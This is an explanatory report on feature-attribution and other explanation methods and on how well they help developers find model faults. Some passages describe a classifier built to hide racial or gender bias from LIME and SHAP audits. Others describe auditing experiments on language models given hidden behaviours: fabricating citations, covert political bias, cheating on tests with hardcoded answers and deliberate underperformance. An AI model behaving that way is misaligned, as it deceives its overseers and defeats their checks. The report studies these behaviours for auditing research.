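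Even a rough explanation can reveal a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. In the post they examined, the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. But LIME can only reveal faults that can be described in terms of the parts it divides an input into, such as words or image patches. If a model classes every sepia-toned photograph as "retro", greying out one patch at a time won't show that.

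### Gradients and relevance propagation

Samek and Müller point out that a gradient explains a change in the prediction, not the prediction itself. In the two-node network, for a 70-year-old with asthma and normal blood pressure, the gradient for age is 0.015 per year. The gradient for asthma is 0, because the second node is inactive and lowering the asthma input from 1 to 0.99 would leave it inactive. But removing the asthma altogether would raise the score by 0.7.

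*Integrated gradients*, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, are meant to avoid this problem. The developer chooses a reference input *r*, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from *r* to the actual input *x*:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - r_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(r + t(x - r)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

The scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the actual image and the reference image, a property called *completeness*. But a pixel that is black in both images gets a score of zero, even if the network responded to its blackness.

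Under the simplest rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output, each node divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed to its sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

Here *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is the activation of node *i*, *w*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the weight from node *i* to node *j*, and *R* is relevance. Other rules treat positive and negative contributions differently. Samek and Müller, who have both worked on the method, list as an advantage that it takes little computation, since it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

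The methods give conflicting accounts of the 70-year-old with asthma. The reference patient is 50, with normal blood pressure and no asthma, and has a score of −3. The actual patient's score is −2.7, so there is a difference of 0.3 to explain:

| Method | Age | Asthma | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one input at a time | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Shapley values | 0.65 | −0.35 | 0.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
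| Relevance propagation, simplest rule | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

Integrated gradients give asthma a score of zero because the second node stays inactive along the whole line from the reference to the patient. A developer who looked only at this result would miss the suspicious effect of asthma. If she chose a 70-year-old without asthma as the reference, the score would be −0.7. The reference determines which contrastive question she is asking, so "Why this risk and not that of the same patient without asthma?" needs a different reference from "Why this risk and not that of a healthy 50-year-old?"

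These methods can still reveal faults. Samek and Müller describe how relevance propagation showed that a prizewinning image classifier recognized many horses by a photographer's copyright mark, boats by the water and trains by the rails. A later method sorted the heatmaps for horse pictures into four clusters, which turned many local explanations into a rough global one. The heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider in one cluster, hurdles and similar surroundings in another, and copyright marks in the other two, one for upright pictures and one for wide pictures.

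### Which methods are really model-agnostic?

Theis and colleagues call LIME, SHAP and relevance propagation "model-agnostic". The label fits LIME but not relevance propagation, which needs the model's layers even though it works on many kinds of model. Samek and Müller call relevance propagation a general framework, and researchers have extended it to clustering and anomaly-detection models by first rewriting them as neural networks.

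Lundberg and Lee describe two model-agnostic ways to approximate SHAP values and four that depend on the type of model, so SHAP as a whole is neither model-agnostic nor model-specific. Kernel SHAP needs only inputs and outputs, Linear SHAP reads the weights of a linear model, and Deep SHAP works backwards through a network's layers. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) reports that later work added a version for trees, and *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) lists the versions by type of model. Because SHAP is a quantity that developers can calculate in several ways, anyone who reports SHAP values should say which way they used.

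It also helps to ask whether two models that always give the same outputs would receive the same scores. Researchers call this property *implementation invariance*. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that SHAP has it and relevance propagation does not. The answer can differ from the answer about access:

| Method | What the developer needs | Same scores for models with the same outputs? |
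|---|---|---|
| LIME, Kernel SHAP | Inputs and outputs | Yes, apart from sampling error |
| Gradients, integrated gradients | Gradients | Yes |
| Deep SHAP, relevance propagation | The network's layers | Not always |

Gradients are the borderline case because software normally calculates them from the model's internals, but they depend only on its input-output relation. Someone with black-box access could estimate them by changing each input slightly.

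### Counterfactuals

A *counterfactual explanation* gives no scores. It states which inputs would have to be different for the model to give a different result. The developer looks for the altered input *x*′ that is closest to the actual input *x* and falls on the other side of a threshold. With the hospital's 10% threshold for high risk, the search is

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{such that } f(x') < 0.1$$

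where *d* measures the size of the change. In the variant model, the patient with all three conditions has a risk of 33.2%. With normal blood pressure, the risk would be 6.3%. If the patient were not old, it would be 7.6%. Either change is enough, so the same prediction has at least two counterfactuals, and the distance *d* decides which one the developer sees. She may also want to exclude changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger.

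The model predicts an 11.9% risk of death for an old patient with no other condition. Apart from being younger, having asthma is the only single change that would make this patient low-risk. A developer who read "this patient would be low-risk if he had asthma" would probably check the training data. The statement is true of the model, but it doesn't follow that asthma would help the patient. Similarly, if the model's output falls when the blood pressure input is raised, raising a patient's actual blood pressure may not reduce the risk of death by as much.

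### Randomization tests

Nobody knows the correct heatmap for a large image network, so researchers test whether heatmaps at least depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones in stages (17 for Inception v3), from the layer nearest the output back to the input. A heatmap that looks the same after the network has lost everything it learned can't help anyone debug the network.

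They also shuffled the labels of the training images, trained new networks until these had memorized over 95% of the wrong labels, and compared their heatmaps with those of networks trained on the correct labels. A method that gives similar heatmaps for both can't explain how the images relate to their labels.

The tests included two methods that adapt gradients for image networks. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the patterns that the last convolutional layer detected, and shows roughly where in the image they appeared. Guided backpropagation calculates gradients backwards through the network but discards the negative ones at each step, which produces crisp outlines.

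Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. The heatmaps from guided backpropagation, and from its combination with Grad-CAM, did not change however many layers of weights the researchers randomized. Guided backpropagation's heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in an image without a trained network.

The results for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the heatmaps. When they ignored whether scores were positive or negative, the heatmaps remained similar, and a bird was still visible after they randomized several blocks. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. The formula multiplies the gradients by the difference between image and reference, so the bird's shape remains visible even when the gradients are noise. A developer who judges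 such a heatmap by eye may therefore recognize the bird and wrongly attribute its shape to what the network computed.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome also depends on the images. If a picture contains one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce heatmaps that outline it. The paper used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. On this task, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. So the original result doesn't prove that guided backpropagation always ignores the model, but a developer still can't rely on the method for single-object pictures.

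Researchers still use the tests. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applied the weight test to a new type of image model and found that its heatmaps changed considerably. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a heatmap can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. A stricter test is to alter the highest-scoring pixels first and see how quickly the prediction falls. Samek and Müller warn against relying on this test alone, because someone could design a method just to score well on it.

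### Hiding a model's bias

LIME and Kernel SHAP run the model on altered inputs, and a dishonest vendor can take advantage of this. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers with two parts, one that decided purely by race or gender and one that used only a harmless feature. A detector made of 100 decision trees classified each input as a real case or an altered copy. Real cases went to the biased part, and altered copies went to the harmless one.

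The detector can easily tell altered copies from real cases because the copies often look nothing like them. LIME adds random noise to each feature, while Kernel SHAP replaces some of a person's features with typical values from other people, which can produce strange combinations. Slack and colleagues trained their detector on both kinds of copy.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) describes tests of classifiers on data about 6,172 defendants in Florida, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. It reports that LIME and SHAP made the classifiers look innocuous, although race or gender alone determined the decisions on real people. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence, so researchers were still working on the problem six years later.

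Developers rarely need to worry that their own models do this, and anyone who can inspect a model's internals could find the detector. But a hospital that audits a vendor's model through its outputs can't rely on a clean LIME or SHAP result. LIME and SHAP can also give misleading results for a model that wasn't designed to fool them, because its behaviour on unrealistic inputs may have little to do with its behaviour on real ones. The model with weights of 5 and −3 for the thermometers is an example.

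### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists about what they count as disagreement between explanations and how they deal with it. Of these, 84% said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. Krishna and colleagues call for better measures to tell which of two conflicting explanations is reliable, which suggests that practitioners have no established way to tell.

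*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it more often. Like sparse training, this could produce a model that is easier to explain. However, it changes the model and doesn't show which explanation of the original was right. Two methods that agree can also miss the same effect. For example, in the table for the 70-year-old, integrated gradients and relevance propagation both show asthma as having no effect.

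Mathematical proofs don't settle such disputes either. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only scores with certain properties, and other researchers proved the same of integrated gradients for a different set of properties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof about integrated gradients fixes in advance the class of methods it considers and the path from the reference to the input. Both proofs can therefore be correct even though the two methods give asthma different scores, −0.35 and 0. The developer still has to decide which properties matter for her question.

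### What an attribution cannot predict

Completeness is a disadvantage for some questions. Suppose age is a model's only input and the score is 1 point higher at 70 than at 50. With a 50-year-old as the reference, every complete method must attribute 1 point of a 70-year-old's score to age. This is true whether the score rises steadily from 50 to 90 or peaks at 65 and then falls, so the developer can't tell from the attribution whether one more year would raise or lower a 70-year-old's score.

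Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this into a general result. It covers methods that are complete and *linear*, which means that when a model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Suppose a developer uses such scores to decide which of two ways a model behaves near an input, for example whether its output rises or falls with age. Her *sensitivity* and *specificity* are the probabilities that she recognizes each behaviour correctly, in the worst case over all the models that behave that way. The theorem states that

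$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1$$

A coin toss also reaches 1. The proof takes any two behaviours near the input and constructs a model that shows each one. The two models differ far from the input in a way that makes their attributions equal.

The theorem applies only to model classes flexible enough to contain these constructions, such as neural networks of moderate size. It doesn't apply to linear models, for which all the methods work. It is a worst-case result, and training might never produce the models in the proof. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a simple family of random curves, the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the local slope at least a quarter of the time.

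They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 examples per data set, they tested whether attributions could predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. To get the true answers, they moved each feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and ran the network again. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, probably because both questions concern small changes. On images, no method clearly beat guessing.

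People do use attributions in this way. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. The same reasoning, applied to integrated gradients in the two-node network, would lead someone to conclude that asthma has no effect on the output. The scores correctly divide the difference from the reference among the inputs, but it is a mistake to read them as predictions of what would happen if an input changed.

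To find out what happens when an input changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing it and running the model. For the variant pneumonia model, eight runs cover every possible patient, but larger problems need many more. For a test of whether a network responds to a ten-pixel watermark, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of networks whose output moves by more than 1% when the pixels change by 5%, with no false alarms. This estimate assumes that the output never changes faster than the pixels do. Without such a limit, the output could change sharply at one combination of pixel values that nobody tried.

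### Attribution for language models

A language model's inputs are the tokens of its prompt. In principle, a developer can choose one token of the answer, delete parts of the prompt and measure how the token's probability changes. With white-box access, she can also calculate integrated gradients. For text, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests using a vector of zeros as the reference for this method.

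Scoring the influence of each prompt token on each answer token gives 200,000 scores for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 200, not counting the influence of earlier answer tokens on later ones. Shapley values for 1,000 tokens would involve 2<sup>1000</sup> combinations. A developer can reduce both numbers by treating each sentence or document as one input. Ten sentences have 1,024 combinations, few enough to run them all, but the scores then don't show which word in a sentence mattered.

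Deleting words can also create unrealistic inputs. Removing "smokes" from "the patient smokes heavily" leaves "the patient heavily", which is not a sentence, so the output may change because of the odd wording as well as the missing information. The developer can instead replace the sentence with a realistic alternative, such as "the patient does not smoke", so that the comparison is explicitly between a heavy smoker and a non-smoker.

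Even accurate input scores leave out the steps between input and output. In the rigged calculation described earlier, the scores might have shown that the question influenced Claude's answer more than the tool's result did, but not that Claude had worked out the answer before it called the tool.

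## Whether these explanations help developers find faults

An explanation helps a developer if she detects or repairs more faults with it than without it, whether or not she likes it. She may trust a faulty model more because its heatmap looks tidy, or find a fault using a heatmap that she considers confusing.

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, point out that each way of testing explanations relies on its own definition of understanding. For satisfaction ratings, understanding a model means feeling that you understand it. For measures of faithfulness, it means having a simpler model with similar results, and for prediction tests, it means being able to say what the model will output. Rachum and colleagues suggest that understanding a mechanism means being able to fix it when it breaks, which is the definition closest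 to what a developer needs.

### Putting a number on help

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) treats an explanation as information for a decision. The decision-maker doesn't know the true state of the world, but she knows how likely each state is and what score each action would earn in it. The value of information is how much it raises her expected score when she makes the best possible use of it.

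Suppose a hospital reviews 100 candidate models, 20 of which have a hidden fault. Releasing a sound model scores 1, releasing a faulty one scores −5, and holding a model back scores 0. Ordinary test cases expose 12 of the faulty models. If the developer releases the other 88, her score is 80 − 8 × 5 = 40. She then also looks at explanations, and holds back any model that they cast doubt on:

| What the explanations do | Score | Gain |
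|---|---|---|
| Expose only faults that the test cases had already exposed | 40 | 0 |
| Expose 4 of the other 8 faulty models | 60 | 20 |
| Expose the same 4, but cast doubt on 8 sound models | 52 | 12 |
| Expose the same 4, but cast doubt on 20 sound models | 40 | 0 |

The explanations in the first row could be perfectly faithful and still be useless to her. In the last row, the false alarms fully offset the benefit of the discoveries, so if there were any more false alarms, she would do better to ignore the explanations.

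Guo and colleagues distinguish three quantities. The *theoretic value* is the most that an ideal decision-maker could gain from the details of each case. The *human-complementary value* is the part of this that people's decisions don't already capture. The *behavioural value* is the change in people's actual results when they receive the explanation, which researchers can measure by giving the explanation to a random half of them. Only the behavioural value measures help as defined above. Researchers can use the other two to find out whether there was anything to gain.

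They also prove that an ideal decision-maker who already has a case's features and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation calculated from the two. An ideal doctor, for example, learns nothing about a patient from SHAP values that isn't in the patient's record. Real doctors can benefit from explanations only because they don't extract everything from the record. But when a developer's question is about the model, an explanation that draws on the model's weights may contain information that isn't in any patient's record.

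In one experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people had to judge whether hotel reviews were fake. Heatmaps from LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points over no explanation, but heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from having any words highlighted. A study that compares an explanation only with no explanation would miss this.

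### Faults that explanations have revealed

In the best-known success, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) showed that an image classifier recognized horses by a photographer's copyright mark. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) had already used LIME to show that a network recognized wolves by the snow behind them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) cite both cases as reasons explanations came to seem effective for finding such faults. They also mention a network that relied on the type of scanner to detect hip fractures.

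Ordinary test scores are bad at revealing these faults. If the test pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures, the copyright mark predicts a horse equally well in both, and the classifier scores well. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) calls such a model "right for the wrong reasons" and says that these faults are hard to identify from predictions and raw data alone. The case for explanations is strongest for these faults, because the developer's usual tests don't reveal them.

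But these are successes that someone chose to publish, so they don't show how often a developer studies heatmaps and misses the fault, or pursues a fault that doesn't exist. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* points out that the result also depends on which cases the developer examines. Someone who looks only at heatmaps of cats, for example, won't see the copyright mark on the horse images.

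Developers can also misread a correct explanation. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) reports as a common finding that practitioners misunderstand interpretability tools, trust them too much and misuse them. It cites a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues of how data scientists use these tools.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues then interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners who tried out a new tool that showed the *weight of evidence*, or how strongly each input counts for one class and against another. For example, a fever might double a patient's odds of having flu. The weight of evidence doesn't account for how common flu is, and if the odds were 1 to 1,000 before, they are still only 2 to 1,000. Most of the practitioners could answer questions with the tool, but some struggled with this idea of a starting probability. Alvarez-Melis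 and colleagues conclude that even experienced practitioners need good tutorials. They studied how people use the tool, so their results don't show whether the tool helped anyone find more faults.

### Planted faults

To count the faults that explanations miss, researchers have to know where the faults are, so they add faults deliberately. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) added faults to the training data, parameters and inputs of image networks and checked whether heatmaps revealed each one.

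For the first fault, they placed every bird in the training pictures against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it could sort pictures of only sky or only bamboo with 97% accuracy. The 15 attribution methods they tested mostly emphasized the background, so a heatmap could reveal this fault.

Other faults were harder to see. When the researchers gave 10% of the training pictures the wrong label, the heatmap for a mislabelled picture looked much like the one from a network that had learned the right label, with a similarity between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. When they reset some of the weights to random values, the heatmaps from methods such as guided backpropagation did not reflect the change, as in the earlier randomization tests. When they gave a network pictures of a kind it had never seen, some heatmaps looked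 normal to the eye, although their ranking of the pixels had almost nothing in common with that of a suitable network.

They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells classifiers of dog breeds. The testers saw pictures, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to recommend each model for sale. The median ratings with the three kinds of heatmap were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for the model that relied on backgrounds. Most testers noticed that this second model's heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended it anyway, and as a group they rejected it less firmly than the other faulty models.

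The testers firmly rejected the model with wrong labels, for example, but mainly because it named the wrong breeds, so they were relying on a black-box test. Adebayo and colleagues caution that this may be specific to dog breeds, since people who can't tell whether a prediction is right might pay more attention to the heatmap. All the testers saw heatmaps, so the study also can't show how they would have done without them.

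The 2022 study added a group that saw no explanations, and half of its 200 participants weren't told what kind of fault the model had. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers had in mind an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

They used X-rays of hands and knees and pictures of dogs, and planted three kinds of cue: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To check whether a network had learned the tag, they added it to pictures that lacked it and counted how often the prediction switched to the class associated with the tag. They called a network flawed if this happened more than 85% of the time and sound if less than 10%.

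Heatmaps highlighted a visible tag both when the network relied on it and when the network ignored it. The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the tag. For the hand X-rays, plain gradients had a similarity to the ideal of 0.65 for the flawed network and 0.56 for the sound one. For the dogs, the sound network scored slightly higher than the flawed one, 0.76 against 0.71. A developer who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have had little reason to conclude that the network relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

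A heatmap can't highlight the tag in pictures that don't contain it. On such pictures, the heatmaps of flawed and sound networks differed quite a lot for three of the four attribution methods, with similarities of 0.32 to 0.42. But a developer doesn't usually have a sound copy of her network for comparison, and some of this difference may come from training a network twice.

The participants then rated dog-breed models as in the first study. Some of them saw heatmaps. Others saw the results of concept activation vectors, which test whether a prediction depends on a chosen concept, or the training pictures that had most influenced a prediction. These are the median ratings, where a lower rating for the flawed model is better:

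| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warned | Flawed model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation vectors | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations were effective for participants who had no warning, because these participants never clearly rejected the flawed model. The ratings in the table are slightly more favorable. Without a warning or an explanation, participants gave both the flawed model and the sound one a 4. With heatmaps or concept activation vectors, but still no warning, they gave the flawed model a 3 and the sound model a 4, which is some help by the definition used here. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a developer who feels undecided may well release the model.

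Only people with both a warning and concept activation vectors rejected the flawed model. This result has limited practical use, because someone who already suspects the tag can simply add it to some pictures and see whether the predictions change, as the researchers did to confirm that their networks were flawed. This test needs no explanation method and no access to the weights.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes such a negative conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may detect cues that nobody suspected. It also proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. The negative findings also concern images. Adebayo and colleagues report that, in a similar test on text, how well attribution methods worked depended on the task, the cue and the data.

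Explanations clearly helped in one study of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Rachum and colleagues report that Olson and colleagues (2021) trained a program to play the video game Space Invaders but hid the position of its own ship from it. After non-experts looked at *counterfactual states*, altered scenes in which the program would have acted differently, the share who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90%. The flaw was simple and the explanation suited it well, which may be why counterfactual states worked so much better here than heatmaps did for the dog classifiers.

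### What the internals add to ordinary testing

A developer with white-box access can still run every black-box test, so reading a model's internals is worth the effort only if she learns something she could not have learned by trying inputs or, with a language model, by asking it.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) states this condition precisely. Suppose a developer wants to predict a model's answer to a new input. She has a transcript of earlier inputs and answers, and perhaps the model's own explanation of how it decides. A signal from inside the model can improve her prediction only if it carries information about the new answer that the transcript, the explanation and the new input don't already give her. Even if she uses the signal perfectly, it can raise her accuracy by at most the square root of half this extra information, measured in nats. For instance, 0.02 nats (about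 0.03 bits) can add at most 10 percentage points.

Earlier comparisons often didn't check what a developer could have learned by asking the model. If a model reveals its rule when asked, an interpretability tool that finds the same rule adds nothing. Zhong and colleagues therefore controlled whether, and how accurately, models described their own rules. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions according to secret rules. Each input listed ten named facts about a case, such as a car for sale, and each rule was a decision tree that depended on one to four of those facts. They trained a third of the models to state their true rule along with the answer, another third to state a false rule about unrelated facts, and the rest to give only the answer.

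The investigators were also language models. One saw ten random inputs with the model's answers, sometimes together with the output of one interpretability tool, and wrote down what it thought the rule was. Another applied that rule to the 90 remaining inputs. The table shows how often the result matched the model's actual answers:

| What the investigator saw besides the ten examples | Models that gave no explanation | Models that explained truthfully | Models that explained falsely |
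|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching, a related method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When a model's own explanation was truthful, reading it worked best. The two gradient-based methods added about 3 to 5 percentage points when that explanation was missing or false. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing brought no reliable gain, given the margin of error of about 2 points on each figure.

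Zhong and colleagues also looked into why. The gradient scores depended largely on whether a fact was part of the rule. The scores from sparse autoencoders were no better than chance at identifying which facts mattered. Like probes, other tools mostly detected which facts were in the input, whether or not the model used them.

The gradients revealed more than the accuracy scores show. The investigators also received a score for naming the right facts, which fell if they missed some or added irrelevant ones. When they had no explanations from the model, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6% to 78.4%. The investigators often knew which facts mattered but got the thresholds wrong, for example by guessing that the model answers yes above 60 when the threshold was 70. With the most complicated rules, no investigator got much beyond 60% accuracy. A developer who only needs to know whether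 her model uses a forbidden fact, such as a patient's race, might benefit more from gradients than the table suggests.

However, a program with no access to the internals did almost as well. It took a vote among the decision trees that fitted the ten examples, and was right 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% of the time in the three columns. It works only if the rule is a decision tree, so it would be no use on most models. Still, its accuracy suggests that an investigator could have gained some of those 3 to 5 points by thinking harder about the same examples.

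The investigators also couldn't choose their inputs. A developer would probably change one fact at a time and see whether the answer changed, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Nobody has yet measured how much of gradients' advantage in *Pando* would remain if investigators could do this, though Zhong and colleagues name it as a natural next step. Zhong and colleagues also let an AI agent spend about 25 hours on 78 attempts to build a better investigator, but it improved on relevance patching by only 1 or 2 points.

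### Looking for an unknown behaviour

A developer who suspects that something is wrong, but doesn't know what, faces a harder problem than the *Pando* investigators, who knew what they had to find out. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it rarely disclosed. One invented citations about AI safety, for example, and another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. Claude Haiku 4.5, another language model, investigated each model 16 times with each tool and succeeded if one of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

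With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were black-box tools that automatically tried many varied inputs, and they raised the success rate to 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0%. The gain came from the automation, since the same three techniques achieved only about 35% when the investigator had to think of the inputs itself.

White-box tools gave mixed results across four groups of models, which differed in how they had learned and concealed their behaviour. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the group that was easiest to investigate, made hardly any difference in the second group, and lowered the rate by nearly 4 percentage points in the other two. Sparse autoencoders helped little in any group. One tool that adjusted the models' activations to make them more honest reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly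 because it led the models to report faults they didn't have.

Internal features did help in some cases. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In one group of models, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features about AI governance suggested what to ask about. But two of the automated black-box tools found it in 15 of 16. No white-box tool found another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, while one black-box tool found it in nearly every run on two of the models.

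Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that a tool could produce the right evidence without helping the investigator. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue. But the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code, and usually missed the cheating. In other cases it followed false leads from a tool and stopped exploring on its own.

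A smaller experiment by Guo and colleagues had a similar outcome. A language model had to judge whether another model's training data had included toxic comments. The three most important features from a sparse autoencoder contained nearly all the useful information. But giving the judge three features raised its accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and five features raised it by 4, much less than an ideal judge would have gained.

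*Pando* and *AuditBench* both found that sparse autoencoders added little. Gradients were the most successful white-box signal in *Pando*, but *AuditBench* didn't include gradient attribution among its tools, so the two papers can't be compared on gradients.

In both, AI agents did the investigating, not people. A human developer might see at once why a feature about programming contests matters, or might lose patience with a list of features that a language model would read to the end. The results therefore apply more to developers who delegate debugging to AI agents than to those who do it themselves. They may not hold even for future agents, since Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable ones may make better use of the tools.

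### Human teams and single cases

There is less evidence about people. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams discovered a language model's hidden objective in an exercise that Marks and colleagues published in 2025. This is a much higher success rate than the AI investigator's, but the tasks were different, and the number of successful teams doesn't show which resources helped them succeed. For example, a team that can search the model's training data may find signs of the objective there without looking inside the model.

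Sheshadri and colleagues describe two other studies that are more favourable to white-box access. In one, teams with only black-box access failed to identify models that deliberately performed below their ability. This shows a limit of black-box testing, but it doesn't show that reading the internals would have been enough. In the other, an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after additional training, and identified the subject of that training significantly more accurately than agents that could only question the model. Developers often have both versions of a model, so this method may be practical for them.

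Laboratories also use internal features to investigate individual cases of puzzling behaviour, as with the attribution graph for Claude's rigged calculation, described earlier. The researchers probably could not have worked out what happened from the model's reply alone. But like the horse pictures, this is a single success, with no count of the cases in which the same method found nothing.

### Scoring explanations by the repair

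All the experiments so far cover only detection or prediction, but a developer who has found a fault still has to fix it. Rachum and colleagues propose a test called EvalXRL that measures the repair, but it has no results yet.

The researchers would take programs trained by reinforcement learning and break them on purpose. In one case, a sensor in a data centre's cooling system reads 5 °C too high. In another, the program learned to control the cooling in summer and now has to do it in winter. An AI coding agent would receive the broken program and one explanation method, which it could use any number of times within a fixed budget. It would then change the code or retrain the program, and its score would be the share of the lost performance it recovered.

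Suppose the program earned 100 points before the researchers broke it and 20 afterwards. If the agent brings it back to 68 with the help of heatmaps, it has recovered 48 of the 80 lost points, for a score of 0.6. If the agent brings it back to 52 without any explanation method, the score is 0.4. The heatmaps' contribution is only the difference, 0.2. Another agent would receive a description of the fault, and its score would show roughly how much a perfect diagnosis helps and how much of the difficulty lies in the repair itself.

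This would measure help almost exactly as defined at the start of this section, but for an AI agent with full access to the code and weights. Rachum and colleagues suggest checking the results against interviews with about 12 human programmers, since people may read a heatmap quite differently than a language model does. They also predict that at least one explanation method will worsen the repair of at least one fault by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause.

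## Why explanations made for developers do not always help lay users

Explanations help developers unevenly, and they probably help lay users even less. Explanation methods state their results in the model's own variables, and interpreting those results takes some knowledge of scales, baselines and correlation, which lay users don't have. Lay users also have a different question, which is why they got this result and what they can do about it.

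The first three premises concern whether a lay user can understand the explanation. The fourth concerns whether it answers the user's question, which it may not do even if the user understands it perfectly. Training or a clearer presentation might solve the problem of understanding, but neither would make the explanation answer a different question.

Theis and colleagues write that the benefits of model-specific methods for developers "do not necessarily carry over" to non-experts, which leaves open that some do. They cite three works for the benefits to developers but none for the failure to carry over. They also don't draw a sharp line between what the two groups want. They write in their results that non-technical users need statistical information about the model, its data sources and its algorithm, and in their conclusion that such users want the model's statistics only occasionally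 and in less detail than developers do.

### What a patient would need to know

Suppose the hospital gives a 70-year-old patient the SHAP values for his prediction from the simple pneumonia formula. He has asthma and normal blood pressure. The hospital's patients are 65 years old on average, 20% have low blood pressure and 10% have asthma.

| Input | SHAP value |
|---|---|
| Age 70 | 0.25 |
| Normal blood pressure | −0.24 |
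| Asthma | −0.63 |

The average score in this hospital is −2.08. Adding the three values gives −2.7, which is a 6.3% risk of death.

The first premise is true here, but it matters little because the patient knows what age, blood pressure and asthma are. It would matter more if the inputs were pixels or if the explanation referred to a node.

The second premise causes more trouble, because the patient would have to know that the −0.63 multiplies his predicted odds of death by about 0.53 and isn't a percentage. He would also need to know that his age raises his predicted risk only because he is older than this hospital's average patient, and that the value for asthma reflects a correlation in the records and doesn't show that asthma protects anyone.

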